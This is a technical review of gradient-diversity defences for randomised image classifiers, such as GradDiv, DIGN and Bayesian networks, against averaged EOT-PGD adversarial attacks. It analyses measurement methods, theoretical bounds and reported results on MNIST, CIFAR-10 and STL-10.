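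The determinant also shrinks quickly as n grows. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.40, the determinant is 0.65 for three gradients and below 10⁻²⁰ for 100. It therefore works better as a training penalty with a small, fixed n, which is how Lee and colleagues use it, than as a way to compare studies.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report signed, absolute and squared cosines together. They compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers that add Gaussian noise to the input. One was an existing robust network with nothing but the noise added, another was their own design, which trains small extra modules inside such a network, and the last had the same modules but learned everything jointly from scratch. At each of 100 images they drew 32 gradients, which gives 496 pairs per image:

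| Average over pairs | Noise only | DIGN | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.429 | 0.001 | 0.507 |
| Absolute cosine | 0.429 | 0.020 | 0.507 |
| Squared cosine | 0.192 | 0.0008 | 0.268 |

In the noise-only network, the average cosine equals the average absolute cosine, so practically no pair of gradients had a negative cosine. In DIGN both averages are close to zero, so the low average cosine isn't the result of large positive and negative values cancelling. Uniformly random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would have an average squared cosine of 1/3,072, or about 0.0003, so DIGN's gradients were somewhat less spread out than random directions. The uncorrected ρ̂ would have barely distinguished DIGN's gradients from orthogonal ones. With 32 draws, it is about 0.179 for a mean cosine of 0.001 and 0.177 for gradients exactly at right angles.

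Ye and colleagues made these measurements without the image filter that they add to the finished defence, so the figures do not show how widely the complete system's gradients scatter.

### Differences in gradient length

Cosines do not depend on length, but an EOT attacker averages the raw gradients, so longer ones count for more. The ratio V/‖m‖² takes length into account, where m = E[g] is the mean gradient and V = E‖g − m‖² is the variance around it. Averaging K draws divides the variance by K, so the attacker's expected squared error, relative to the squared length of the mean, is V/(K‖m‖²).

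Both parts of the ratio come from the same n gradients, this time without dividing by their lengths. The average of gᵢ·gⱼ over pairs of different draws estimates ‖m‖², and subtracting this from the average of ‖gᵢ‖² estimates V. Squaring the length of the sample mean would overstate ‖m‖² by V/n on average, just as ρ̂² overstates ρ².

If all gradients have the same length, V/‖m‖² equals (1 − c)/c. For the two networks in the MNIST example, this ratio would be about 1.5 and 77.

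When gradients differ in length, a ratio estimated from their cosines can be far off. Suppose one draw in five has a gradient of length 10 in a fixed direction, and the others have length 1 and random directions. Then ρ is 0.2 and c is 0.04, which would suggest a ratio of 24. But the mean gradient has length 2 and V is 16.8, so the true ratio is only 4.2, and the attacker can find the common direction with far fewer draws than the cosines suggest. Lengths are likely to differ with cross-entropy loss, because a sample model that is very confident in the correct label has a short gradient.

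The variance is hard to interpret without the mean. Däubener and Fischer measured both on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. In two networks with random weights, the mean gradients had similar lengths, 0.52 and 0.50, but the average standard deviation of a gradient entry was 0.032 in one and 0.096 in the other, so V/‖m‖² differed roughly tenfold. Two networks with noisy inputs had much larger standard deviations, 1.6 and 1.8, but their gradients were about 49 long, so they varied less relative to their length. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation is rounded to 0.0000, so the ratio can't be calculated from the reported figures.

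### Comparing draws with their average

Sitawarin and colleagues compared each gradient with the mean gradient rather than comparing gradients in pairs. They recorded the cosine between the two and the percentage of entries with matching signs. The sign percentage is directly relevant to ℓ∞ attacks. Both measures correlated strongly with the variance.

However, each gradient is itself part of the sample mean, which inflates the measured agreement. For unit vectors, the average cosine with their own mean is exactly ρ̂, so ten gradients at right angles to each other still have an average of 0.32. The same bias affects signs: with three draws of random signs, an entry agrees with the majority 75% of the time, rather than 50%.

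The remedy is to compare the average gradient with the gradient of a draw left out of the average. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* did this for classifiers that first clean the image with a randomised generative model. The EOT gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.168 (standard deviation 0.098) with the gradient of the draw used to classify the image, barely higher than the correlation between gradients from different draws.

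### Clean images and attacked images

A measurement at the clean image describes only the start of an attack. The gradients may line up or scatter further as the attack changes the image. The MNIST example uses only the clean image, so it does not show how scattered the gradients would be after several PGD steps.

To isolate the effect of the randomness, an evaluator can stop the attack at a given step, hold that image fixed and compare the gradients of many newly sampled models. Comparing gradients from successive steps of one attack mixes this effect with that of the changing image, because even a deterministic network's gradient turns as the image moves across a curved loss surface. According to Ye and colleagues, the BaRT paper reported nearly orthogonal gradients between successive PGD steps, but both the image and the random transformations change between those steps.

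### A measuring protocol

1. Use the complete network as it will be deployed, including any filter, and differentiate exactly wherever possible. State the loss, because the scatter depends on it.
2. Choose at least 100 test images at random. At each one, draw at least 32 sample models independently and keep the full gradients. Count any that are exactly zero, since they have no direction and may be a sign of numerical trouble.
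3. Compute ĉ, the mean squared cosine and V/‖m‖² for each image. If the estimate of ‖m‖² is zero or negative, report that the ratio is too large to measure with this n.
4. Report the spread across images as well as the average, and always give n. The 496 pairs from 32 draws are not independent, so do not compute error bars as if they were.
5. Run EOT-PGD and repeat the measurement with new draws at the images it has reached early, midway and at the end.
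6. Measure an undefended or ordinary randomised network in the same way, with the same images, loss and n.

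## Why scattered gradients weaken the averaged attack

An EOT attacker must choose one perturbation before the network draws its random values. If the sample models' loss gradients point in similar directions, one perturbation can raise the loss of nearly all of them, but if the gradients are scattered, a perturbation that raises one model's loss has little effect on another's. Averaging more gradients only partly offsets this, and the mean pairwise cosine c largely determines how much.

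### The gain from one small step

A small perturbation δ raises the loss of a sample model with loss gradient g by about g·δ. Averaged over all the draws the network could make, the increase is

E[L(f(x + δ), y) − L(f(x), y)] ≈ m·δ, where m = E[g]

To first order, only the mean gradient m matters. An attacker with an ℓ2 step of length α does best by moving along m, which raises the expected loss by α‖m‖₂. With an ℓ∞ step, the best choice is α · sign(m), which raises it by α‖m‖₁, where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of m's entries. EOT-PGD takes these steps when it averages enough draws. Lee and colleagues conclude that the EOT direction is locally optimal, meaning that no other small step raises the expected loss more. The length of m still limits the gain.

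An attacker who knew in advance which network would be drawn could choose a perturbation for that network and gain αE‖g‖₁ on average. Ye and colleagues therefore use the ratio ‖m‖₁/E‖g‖₁, which lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the networks' sensitivity that a shared perturbation can exploit. In the earlier example with gradients (0.6, 0.2), (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.5), the shared step gained 0.4α on average and separate steps would have gained 0.8α, so the ratio is one half.

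Lee and colleagues also tested directly how much a wrong direction weakens the attack. They ran PGD with the true gradient rotated by a fixed angle, about a new random axis at every step. As the angle grew from 0° to 90°, the increase in loss shrank roughly along a cosine curve, as expected from the inner product, and accuracy under attack rose.

### Theorem 1 and the condition it needs

The main theoretical result in *GradDiv*, its Theorem 1, links this gain to the mean resultant length ρ. Suppose that no loss gradient at x is longer than M. For an ℓ2 step of length α, the theorem states that

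expected loss increase ≤ αMρ + O(α²)

where O(α²) stands for terms that shrink with the square of the step. For an ℓ∞ step, the ℓ1 length of the average unit gradient replaces ρ. In p dimensions that can be as much as √p times larger, or 28 times on MNIST.

The proof starts from the gain α‖m‖ and derives ‖m‖ ≤ Mρ by replacing the length of every gradient in the average with M. This step is invalid because gradients stretched to the same length may cancel when the originals did not. For example, if the input is a single number and the gradient is +10 or −1 with equal probability, the unit directions are +1 and −1, so ρ = 0 and the theorem's bound on the first-order increase is zero. But the mean gradient is 4.5, so a step of α upwards raises the expected loss by 4.5α.

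The bound does hold when the length of a gradient is unrelated to its direction. The mean gradient is then the average length times the average direction, so ‖m‖₂ = ℓ̄ρ, where ℓ̄ is the average length and cannot exceed M. Without that condition, a correct bound needs a second term:

‖m‖₂ ≤ ℓ̄ρ + s√(1 − ρ²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gradient lengths. The extra term comes from the covariance between length and direction, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by s√(1 − ρ²). In the example, ℓ̄ = 5.5, s = 4.5 and ρ = 0, so the bound is exactly 4.5. Such a case is plausible. If the models that are unsure of the label tend to agree on a direction, their long gradients will dominate the average even when ρ is close to zero. A low ρ therefore doesn't show that the averaged attack is weak unless ‖m‖ is also small.

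On MNIST, Lee and colleagues found that the loss increase under EOT-PGD was about 75% smaller after they trained Adv-BNN to scatter its gradients, and ρ̂ had fallen by a similar proportion. They present this as confirmation of the theorem, but the test is loose. They measured ρ̂ on one clean image, and the attack took 20 steps of 0.1 within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With steps that large, terms of order α² are unlikely to be negligible.

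### How closely an average of K gradients matches a new one

The attacker doesn't know m and has to estimate it from K draws. To see how much this weakens the attack, suppose that all gradients have length 1. Let ḡ be the average of the K drawn gradients, and let g′ be the gradient of the model that will classify the image.

1. Each of the K gradients has an expected inner product of c with g′, so the expected value of ḡ·g′ is also c.
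2. By the previous section's formula for ρ̂², with K in place of n, the expected squared length of ḡ is 1/K + (K − 1)c/K.
3. Dividing the inner product by the length gives the approximate cosine between ḡ and g′:

c / √(1/K + (K − 1)c/K)

The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. The error is usually small when the gradients scatter over many dimensions, since the length of ḡ then varies little.

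The table below applies it to three values of c from the previous section: 0.40 for the ordinary Adv-BNN, 0.013 for the Adv-BNN trained for scatter, and 0.00095 for DIGN without its image filter.

| K | c = 0.40 | c = 0.013 | c = 0.00095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.0021 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.039 | 0.0030 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.052 | 0.0042 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.086 | 0.0091 |
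| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.110 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 0.63 | 0.114 | 0.031 |

The bottom row is √c, or ρ, which the attacker cannot exceed by sampling more. The same limit applies to every attack that fixes its direction before the draw, because the average cosine between a fixed unit vector u and a random unit gradient v is u·E[v], which is at most ρ.

The rest of the table reflects how many draws the attacker needs. Reaching 71% of the ceiling takes about (1 − c)/c draws, and reaching 90% takes about 4.3 times as many. At c = 0.40 that means 2 and 7 draws, so an ordinary attack with K = 10 is already close to its best. At c = 0.013 it means about 76 and 324 draws, and at c = 0.00095 about 1,050 and 4,480. Unlike the ceiling, this protection disappears when the attacker uses more computation. Robustness measured at K = 10 includes both the effect of the ceiling and the effect of taking too few draws.

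Ye and colleagues measure the sampling error without assuming that the gradients have equal lengths. They use the relative squared error from the previous section, V/(K‖m‖²), where V is the variance of the gradients around m. K is in the denominator because the draws are independent, so the cross terms between their deviations average to zero. If the gradients do have equal lengths, this error falls to 1 at (1 − c)/c draws, the same number needed to reach 71% of the ceiling.

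If the gradients differ in length, the formula still works with c replaced by ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + V). In the previous section's example, where one draw in five had a gradient ten times as long as the others, c was 0.04, which suggested a ceiling of 0.20. The replacement is 0.19, which gives a ceiling of 0.44. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared a mean cosine with this ratio on 15 image classifiers, varying the gradients through small random changes to the input. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the ratio was about 0.5 and the cosine was 0.15 higher. For an adversarially trained classifier with much steadier gradients, the gap was 0.008. Their cosine isn't quite c, because it compares perturbed gradients with the clean one, but the cosine and the ratio can evidently differ a good deal when gradients are noisy.

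### Ceiling and sampling cost in measured accuracy

According to the table, raising K should matter little for an ordinary randomised network and more for one with scattered gradients. Lee and colleagues report accuracies that fit this. On MNIST at a budget of 0.36, raising K from 5 to 20 lowered the accuracy of Adv-BNN from 28.55% to 25.82%. It lowered the accuracy of the version trained for scattered gradients from 68.34% to 63.34%, which was still far higher than Adv-BNN's.

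On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, the network trained for scatter led by 6.8 points at K = 5 (53.63% against 46.81%) but by only 0.4 points at K = 20 (44.88% against 44.49%). Nearly all of its advantage at K = 5 therefore came from the attack needing more samples, and three more doublings of K might have reversed the order.

One result contradicts the first-order account. On MNIST at a budget of 0.38, raising K above 20 weakened the attack on the scattered network. More draws give a better estimate of the mean gradient, so something else must have weakened the attack. It took coarse steps, each a quarter of the budget, and noise in their direction may have helped it explore. Accuracy at the most damaging K was an upper bound that a better-tuned attack could have lowered.

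According to the table, K = 30 reaches only about 17% of the ceiling for DIGN without its filter. Ye and colleagues measured this model's accuracy under 20-step PGD as 74.90% at K = 5, 70.33% at K = 20 and 68.67% at K = 30. The decline had slowed but not stopped, as expected for an attack still far below its ceiling.

### Small pools of models

All of this assumes that the classifying model is new to the attacker. That assumption fails when a network picks at random from a few fixed models, since the attacker can compute the gradient of each one.

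Suppose four models have unit gradients at right angles to one another. The average of these gradients has length 1/2 and an inner product of 1/4 with each of them, so its cosine with each is 0.5. That is not much below the 0.63 for the ordinary Adv-BNN, even though an evaluator who compared the four gradients in pairs would report a mean cosine of zero. The attacker can also compute m exactly from the four gradients, without estimating it by sampling. For N orthogonal gradients the cosine is 1/√N, so it takes 100 models to bring it down to 0.1.

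The earlier formula gives the right answer once c accounts for drawing the same model more than once. Two independent draws from a pool of four pick the same model a quarter of the time, so c is 0.25 and √c is 0.5.

*DRIFT* trained a pool of four small image filters to have diverging gradients. Its theorem states that the chance of a perturbation made on one filter also working on another is at most a constant times the squared cosine between their gradients. The theorem applies only to perturbations made on a single filter, so it doesn't cover an attacker who averages the gradients of all four. The squaring is also doubtful, because the proof sketch begins with a first-order expansion, in which the loss increase is proportional to the cosine itself. At a cosine of 0.1, the transferred perturbation keeps 10% of its effect on the loss, whereas the squared cosine would suggest 1%.

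With a small pool, the direction that most raises the expected loss may not cause the most errors. Suppose each of the four models changes its answer only if the perturbation has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its gradient. The average of all four gradients has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so it fools none of the models. The average of any two has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so it fools the network half the time. If EOT fails against a small pool, the evaluator should also attack subsets of it.

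### From a higher loss to a wrong label

A rise in loss matters only if it changes the prediction. Däubener and Fischer worked out when that happens for a network that averages class scores over its prediction draws. Write D_j for the margin over a wrong class j, which is the averaged score of the correct class minus that of class j. Let α_j be the angle between the perturbation δ and the direction in which D_j falls fastest. If the scores are linear in the input, the prediction stays correct exactly when, for every wrong class with cos α_j > 0,

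D_j / (‖∇D_j‖₂ · cos α_j) > ‖δ‖₂

The left side is the distance to the decision boundary in the direction of the attack. If cos α_j is zero or negative, the perturbation never reaches the boundary with class j, however long it is.

For example, if the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 4, an attacker moving in the ideal direction reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.25. If the attacker's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the ideal one, the distance is 2.5. A wider margin or a shorter gradient would protect a deterministic network just as well, but the angle comes from the mismatch between the attacker's random draws and the network's.

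In a test of the linear condition on 100 Fashion-MNIST images, the share of images that satisfied it closely matched a Bayesian network's accuracy under attack when the perturbations were short.

They then varied the number of draws used for each attack, from 1 to 100 and in some cases 1,000. Their networks had random weights, noisy inputs or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. In all of them, more attack draws raised the cosine and lowered the accuracy, but with diminishing returns. For the Bayesian network, 1,000 draws were barely better than 100. They saw the same pattern with 100-step PGD.

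The clearest figures come from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, where they added random values to the last layer of an adversarially trained network:

| Attack draws | Accuracy under attack | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.00% | 0.203 |
| 5 | 45.00% | 0.255 |
| 10 | 43.90% | 0.268 |

These cosines grow with K much as the formula predicts. Fitting the formula to the first two rows gives c ≈ 0.54 and a predicted cosine of 0.265 for ten draws, very close to the measured value. The fit also gives a limit of about 0.276, so more than ten draws would have added little. The cosines are lower than this value of c would imply, partly because an ℓ∞ attack keeps only the signs of the gradient.

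Däubener and Fischer have no closed formula for the expected angle, but they conjecture that it grows with the gradient variance V and shrinks as the mean gradient m gets longer. Their simulations with pairs of 1,000-dimensional Gaussian vectors were consistent with this, as were results from two Fashion-MNIST networks with the same architecture and mean gradients of similar length. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the network with roughly ten times the V/‖m‖² kept 47.96% accuracy, and the other kept 36.50%. The networks had different training objectives, however, so the variance may not account for the whole difference.

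### Why averaging predictions does not undo the protection

If a network averages many draws to make a prediction, its gradient is an average too and lies closer to m. One might expect this to help the attacker, whose proxy gradient also approximates m. The angle does shrink, but so does the length of the network's gradient, because the scattered parts cancel. The condition above contains only the product of the two:

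‖∇D_j‖₂ · cos α_j = −∇D_j · δ/‖δ‖₂

The attack draws and prediction draws are independent, so the expected value of the right side is the product of two separate averages. The number of prediction draws doesn't affect either average.

For unit gradients with c = 0.013 and an attacker who averages K = 20 draws, the gradient of a single prediction draw has length 1 and a cosine of 0.052 with the attack. The average gradient over 100 prediction draws has length 0.151 and a cosine of 0.34 with the attack. The product of length and cosine is 0.052 in both cases.

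The measurements mostly agree. Däubener and Fischer used 100 attack draws and varied the prediction draws from 1 to 100:

| Network | Clean accuracy, 1 → 100 draws | Accuracy under attack, 1 → 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Fashion-MNIST | 83.03% → 85.21% | 35.76% → 36.50% |
| Infinite mixture, Fashion-MNIST | 79.15% → 85.72% | 44.67% → 47.96% |
| Noisy input (variance 0.1), Fashion-MNIST | 85.76% → 88.27% | 40.63% → 39.67% |
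| Dropout 0.6, CIFAR-10 | 92.68% → 93.69% | 47.18% → 47.02% |

The infinite mixture, another network with random weights, was the exception, gaining 3.3 points under attack. It also gained 6.6 points on clean images, so fewer ordinary mistakes probably account for much of its gain under attack.

The argument is about the average effect of an attack. Accuracy on a particular image can still change, because averaging makes both right and wrong answers more consistent. In these experiments the two effects roughly cancelled across the test images, but they may not for another network or budget.

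### Curvature

The first-order argument uses gradients at a single point, but gradients that conflict there can align a short distance away. Take two models with one input value x and losses x + 5x² and −x + 5x². At x = 0 their gradients are +1 and −1, so the mean gradient is zero and EOT has no direction to follow. At x = 0.2 the gradients are 3 and 1, so increasing x raises both losses. An attack that starts from a random point within the budget would have a nonzero mean gradient to follow at its first step.

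Däubener and Fischer extend their condition to curved scores by adding a term to the denominator:

D_j / (‖∇D_j‖₂ · cos α_j + (L/2)‖δ‖₂) > ‖δ‖₂

where L limits how quickly the gradient of the margin can change. (They define L for each class score separately. The difference of two such scores can curve twice as fast, so under their definition the added term should be L‖δ‖₂.) Meeting this condition guarantees a correct prediction, but failing it does not imply an error.

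The guarantee is weak in practice. The Bayesian network was smoothed with noise to ensure L ≤ 20, and its scores are probabilities, so its margin is at most 1. Even with δ at a right angle to the gradient, the condition then requires 10‖δ‖₂² < 1, so the guarantee can't cover perturbations longer than 0.32. The experiments usually allowed perturbations of up to 1.5 on that dataset.

*TRS* (2021) makes curvature central to its analysis of deterministic ensembles, which combine several fixed models. It points out that two decision boundaries can be at right angles almost everywhere and still run arbitrarily close together, for example by zigzagging around each other. Perturbations would then transfer despite the orthogonal gradients. For targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong label, its upper bound on the probability of transfer has the denominator

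ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²

A larger denominator means less transfer. ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model has for the target label, B is the largest gradient length, S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, and β is the limit on curvature. Going from parallel gradients (S = 1) to orthogonal ones (S = 0) reduces the middle term by only 15%, so making the gradients shorter and the models smoother can matter more.

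The experiments in *TRS* support this. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to reduce the cosines between gradients had 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 0.02, but 0.0% under 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01. Adding a penalty on gradient length at the training images raised the PGD figure to 15.7%, and penalising the longest gradients in the neighbourhood of each image raised it to 50.5%. These ensembles draw no random values, so the attacker had their exact gradients, and the experiments don't measure how many samples EOT needs. They do show that an ensemble can have scattered gradients at the clean image and still have no robustness a few steps away.

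### Many steps

Repeated steps also help the attacker because noise cancels across them, provided the mean gradient changes little during the attack. Twenty steps with K = 20 then work somewhat like one average over 400 draws. At c = 0.013, this raises the cosine from 0.052 to about 0.10, close to the ceiling of 0.114. The table therefore shows how many draws are needed in a single step, and a long attack can spread them over many steps. The noise cancels less completely when the attack takes the sign of each gradient and clips the perturbation to stay within the budget.

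For the same reason, gradients at the clean image are a poor guide to how a long attack will end. Jiang and Chen studied ten-step attacks that build a perturbation on one ImageNet classifier and transfer it to another, and tried to predict for which images random resizing during the attack would change the outcome. The change in gradient alignment at the clean image did not predict this for any of the eight pairs of classifiers. Alignment averaged over the ten steps was a significant predictor for all eight, although the median correlation was only 0.22. Their classifiers were fixed networks with different weights, not draws from one randomised network, but in both cases it is difficult to predict ten steps from the first gradient.

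### High dimensions

Whether a cosine of 0.1 is harmless depends on how far the attacker may move. Under the linear condition, an attack succeeds once its cosine exceeds the distance to the boundary in the ideal direction divided by the length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If the boundary is 0.1 away, a cosine of 0.057 is enough, which is half the ceiling for c = 0.013 and only slightly more than one step achieves with K = 20. A boundary 0.5 away requires a cosine of 0.29, which no amount of averaging can reach on a network with c = 0.013.

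Larger images make the attacker's task easier for a given distance. At 224 by 224 pixels in colour, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, the same 8/255 gives a length of 12.2, and a boundary 0.1 away requires a cosine of just 0.008. The ceiling for c = 0.00095, about 0.031, is well above that. Scattered gradients therefore multiply the distance a network already has, and do little when its boundaries are very close, so they are better suited to adversarially trained networks, as used by Lee and colleagues and Ye and colleagues.

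## Training a randomised network to scatter its gradients

A designer can train a randomised network to scatter its gradients by adding a penalty to the loss. For each training image, the procedure draws a few sample models, compares their gradients, and penalises gradients that point in similar directions. Bender, Li and colleagues trained Bayesian neural networks this way in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). Lee, Kim and Lee followed in 2021 with GradDiv, which appeared in IEEE TPAMI in 2023.

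### The penalties of Bender and colleagues

Bender and colleagues wanted every pixel to matter about equally to the prediction, because a network that relies on a few pixels is easy to attack. They therefore tried to make the gradient of the network's output point in every direction equally often. (This is the gradient of a class score or probability, not of the loss.) For each image they drew ten sample models and divided each output gradient by its length to get a unit vector u. With D image values and averages taken over the draws, they used three penalties:

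- mean penalty: Σ_d (E[u_d])²
- variance penalty: Σ_d (Var[u_d] − 1/D)²
- non-sparse penalty: −E‖u‖₁

The mean penalty is ρ² for the output gradients, or their mean pairwise cosine. The variance penalty is lowest when every pixel contributes equally to the variation between draws.

The non-sparse penalty favours gradients whose entries have similar sizes. It is computed separately for each draw, so it does not directly scatter the gradients, and ten identical ones could satisfy it perfectly. It might even help an ℓ∞ attacker, because for a given ℓ2 length, the attacker's first-order gain, ε‖g‖₁, is largest when all the entries have the same size.

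Ten draws per image take a lot of computation. Standard software for Bayesian networks shares some of the random weights across a whole batch of images, so Bender and colleagues had to run the network ten times for each batch. To save computation, they randomised only about the last quarter of the layers and ran the fixed layers once.

They did not run an attack during training, but in some experiments they added adversarial images computed beforehand on an ordinary network of the same architecture. The following table shows accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The black-box attack used published adversarial images from another source.

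| Training | PGD | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, no penalty | 0.9% | 56.4% |
| Mean penalty | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| Mean and variance | 70.0% | 61.8% |
| Mean and non-sparse | 94.0% | 54.3% |
| All three penalties | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Precomputed images, no penalty | 2.1% | 93.6% |
| Mean, non-sparse and precomputed images | 95.8% | 89.9% |

A white-box attacker could also submit the black-box images, so the network with all three penalties has at most 59.8% robust accuracy, far below its 95.8% under PGD. Bender and colleagues suspected that the added penalties were masking gradients, particularly the non-sparse one. The mean penalty, which directly measures scatter, produced no such gap when used alone.

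They concluded that the precomputed images largely fixed the problem, because black-box accuracy rose to 89.9%. However, a network trained on the same images without any penalty reached 93.6% black-box accuracy, and PGD still reduced its accuracy to 2.1%. Training on transferred images protects against such images, so the rise to 89.9% is little evidence that the 95.8% accuracy under PGD reflects real robustness.

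On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, the mean penalty raised accuracy under PGD only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Adding the non-sparse penalty raised it to 47.7%, and adding precomputed images as well raised it to 72.3%. Bender and colleagues saw no sign of masking here, since the white-box attacks did more damage than the black-box ones. But the best network's accuracy barely fell as the budget grew, from 73.2% at 0.015 to 73.0% at 0.07, which is one of the warning signs of a weak attack.

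### GradDiv's three penalties

Lee and colleagues penalised the alignment of the loss gradients, which are the ones that PGD follows. They also kept adversarial training and added the penalty to Adv-BNN's existing objective. For n sample models with unit loss gradients v₁, …, vₙ, they proposed three alternatives:

- R_κ = κ̂/p
- R_mean = ĉ
- R_DPP = −log det(VᵀV), where the columns of V are the unit gradients

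The first is the estimated concentration parameter divided by the number of image values, and the second is the mean pairwise cosine. The third is named after determinantal point processes, a family of probability models that favour varied selections. The third measure is small when the gradients span a large volume.

Lee and colleagues found that three gradients per input were enough. With n = 3 and the same cosine between every pair, the penalties have these values, assuming p is large:

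| Cosine of each pair | R_κ | R_mean | R_DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 0.9 | 3.58 |
| 0.4 | 1.94 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | infinite |

R_κ and R_DPP rise steeply when gradients are nearly parallel, while R_mean applies the same pressure at every angle. In the last row, the three gradients lie in a plane at 120° to each other and sum to zero. R_κ and R_mean are at their lowest here, but R_DPP is infinite because the gradients span no volume.

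A network can't produce this cancelling arrangement on every draw. The expected cosine is ρ², so R_mean can't fall below zero when averaged over many batches. For R_κ, a value near 0.87 in the training log is a sign of nearly orthogonal gradients, so there is no need to wait for it to reach zero.

All three penalties ignore gradient length, so they can lower ρ without shortening the mean gradient by as much.

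Lee and colleagues also tried penalising the largest cosine, or a smooth approximation of it. On MNIST they found no significant difference in robust accuracy between the penalties. Each of the three main penalties also reduced the measures targeted by the other two, so the choice between them may matter less than the weight.

### The training procedure

For each batch of images, the procedure is:

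1. Run ten PGD steps against the current network, each a quarter of the training budget. That budget was 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on STL-10.
2. Compute Adv-BNN's usual loss on the perturbed images, with its penalty on the distribution of weights scaled by 0.02.
3. Draw three sample models, compute each one's loss gradient with respect to the input, and calculate one of the penalties, R.
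4. Add λR to the loss and update the mean and spread of every weight.

The weight λ starts at zero. It stays there for a warm-up period and then rises linearly to its target during a ramp-up period, which Lee and colleagues introduced to stabilise training:

| Dataset | Epochs | Warm-up | Ramp-up | Chosen penalty | Target λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60 | 3 | 20 | R_κ | 1 |
| STL-10 | 120 | 6 | 60 | R_mean | 0.7 |
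| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 6 | 90 | R_DPP | 1 |

Without the penalty, the gradients tended to become more aligned during training, especially in the first 30 epochs (passes through the training images) on MNIST. With the penalty, they began to spread after the warm-up, and by the end of training the determinant for three gradients was close to its maximum of 1.

Lee and colleagues held out the last 5,000 training images on MNIST and 10% of the training set on the other two datasets, and used these images to choose the penalty and λ. They tried values of λ from 0.05 to 10. Anyone repeating this search should use an attack with a large K, to avoid favouring gradients that merely take many samples to average.

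Adv-BNN suits this method because its randomness is trainable, so the penalty can change both the mean and the spread of each weight. When a network's noise is set by hand, the penalty can change only how the network responds to it.

The penalty makes training slower, because it depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. To update the weights, the software has to differentiate that derivative again, this time with respect to the weights:

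∂/∂θ [∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y)]

It does this by backpropagating through the earlier backward pass, which also requires keeping the intermediate values of all three sample models in memory. Each input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and differentiating through it takes roughly the same amount of compute again. The three gradients therefore add the equivalent of about six ordinary training passes to the roughly eleven needed for ten-step adversarial training, so training takes about 50% longer.

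Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, criticise GradDiv and similar methods for this drawback. They trained ensembles of fixed networks with a form of dropout that keeps different activations in each member. On CIFAR-10, the members' gradients were close to orthogonal without any penalty on the gradients.

### Results on CIFAR-10

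The main test used VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and averaged 20 sample models for each prediction. The PGD attacks ran for 50 steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the attacker's draws:

| Attack | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN with GradDiv | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.78% | 77.51% | 1.73 |
| PGD on one fixed sample model | 66.32% | 75.72% | 9.40 |
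| PGD with one fresh draw per step | 50.31% | 59.24% | 8.93 |
| EOT-PGD, K = 10 | 43.39% | 45.88% | 2.49 |

GradDiv's advantage shrank from about 9 points to 2.5 when the attacker averaged ten draws. The 45.88% figure has a standard deviation of 1.68 points, so the remaining gain is not large compared with the variation in the measurements.

The supplement to *GradDiv* has results for more values of K at a slightly smaller budget, 0.03:

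| K | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN with GradDiv | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.81% | 53.63% | 6.82 |
| 10 | 45.46% | 49.17% | 3.71 |
| 20 | 44.49% | 44.88% | 0.39 |

Each doubling of K lowered GradDiv's accuracy by more than 4 points and Adv-BNN's by about 1. GradDiv's decline had barely slowed by K = 20. Across the budgets tested at K = 20, GradDiv's accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below Adv-BNN's at 0.01 to 2.3 points above it at 0.07.

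Unlike extra draws, extra steps barely strengthened the attack. When Lee and colleagues ran it for up to 200 steps, accuracy fell only 0.33 points below its value at 50 steps, probably because more steps do not correct the sign errors caused by averaging too few draws.

Under the most damaging attack on each, GradDiv had 45.77% robust accuracy and a network with ordinary adversarial training had 35.44%, but that comparison network was weak. The 2018 network on RobustBench has 44.04% at the same budget, and the best deterministic networks now reach 74 to 75%. The CIFAR-10 experiment therefore shows what the penalty adds to one fairly small network, but does not show that the resulting defence is competitive.

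### Results on STL-10 and MNIST

The gain shrank less on STL-10 as K increased. At a budget of 0.03, GradDiv led Adv-BNN by 8.8 points at K = 5, 8.3 at K = 10 and 7.3 at K = 20, where GradDiv had 38.94% accuracy and Adv-BNN had 31.65%. At K = 20, the lead was between 6.0 and 7.7 points at every budget from 0.01 to 0.07. Lee and colleagues report no significant difference with more draws.

Part of this gain came from better accuracy on clean inputs, which rose from 54.85% to 60.31%. Lee and colleagues suggest that more varied sample models make a better ensemble. But GradDiv also kept 65% of its clean accuracy under attack at the 0.03 budget, compared with 58% for Adv-BNN. This is the best evidence in the paper that the penalty does more than make the attacker work harder.

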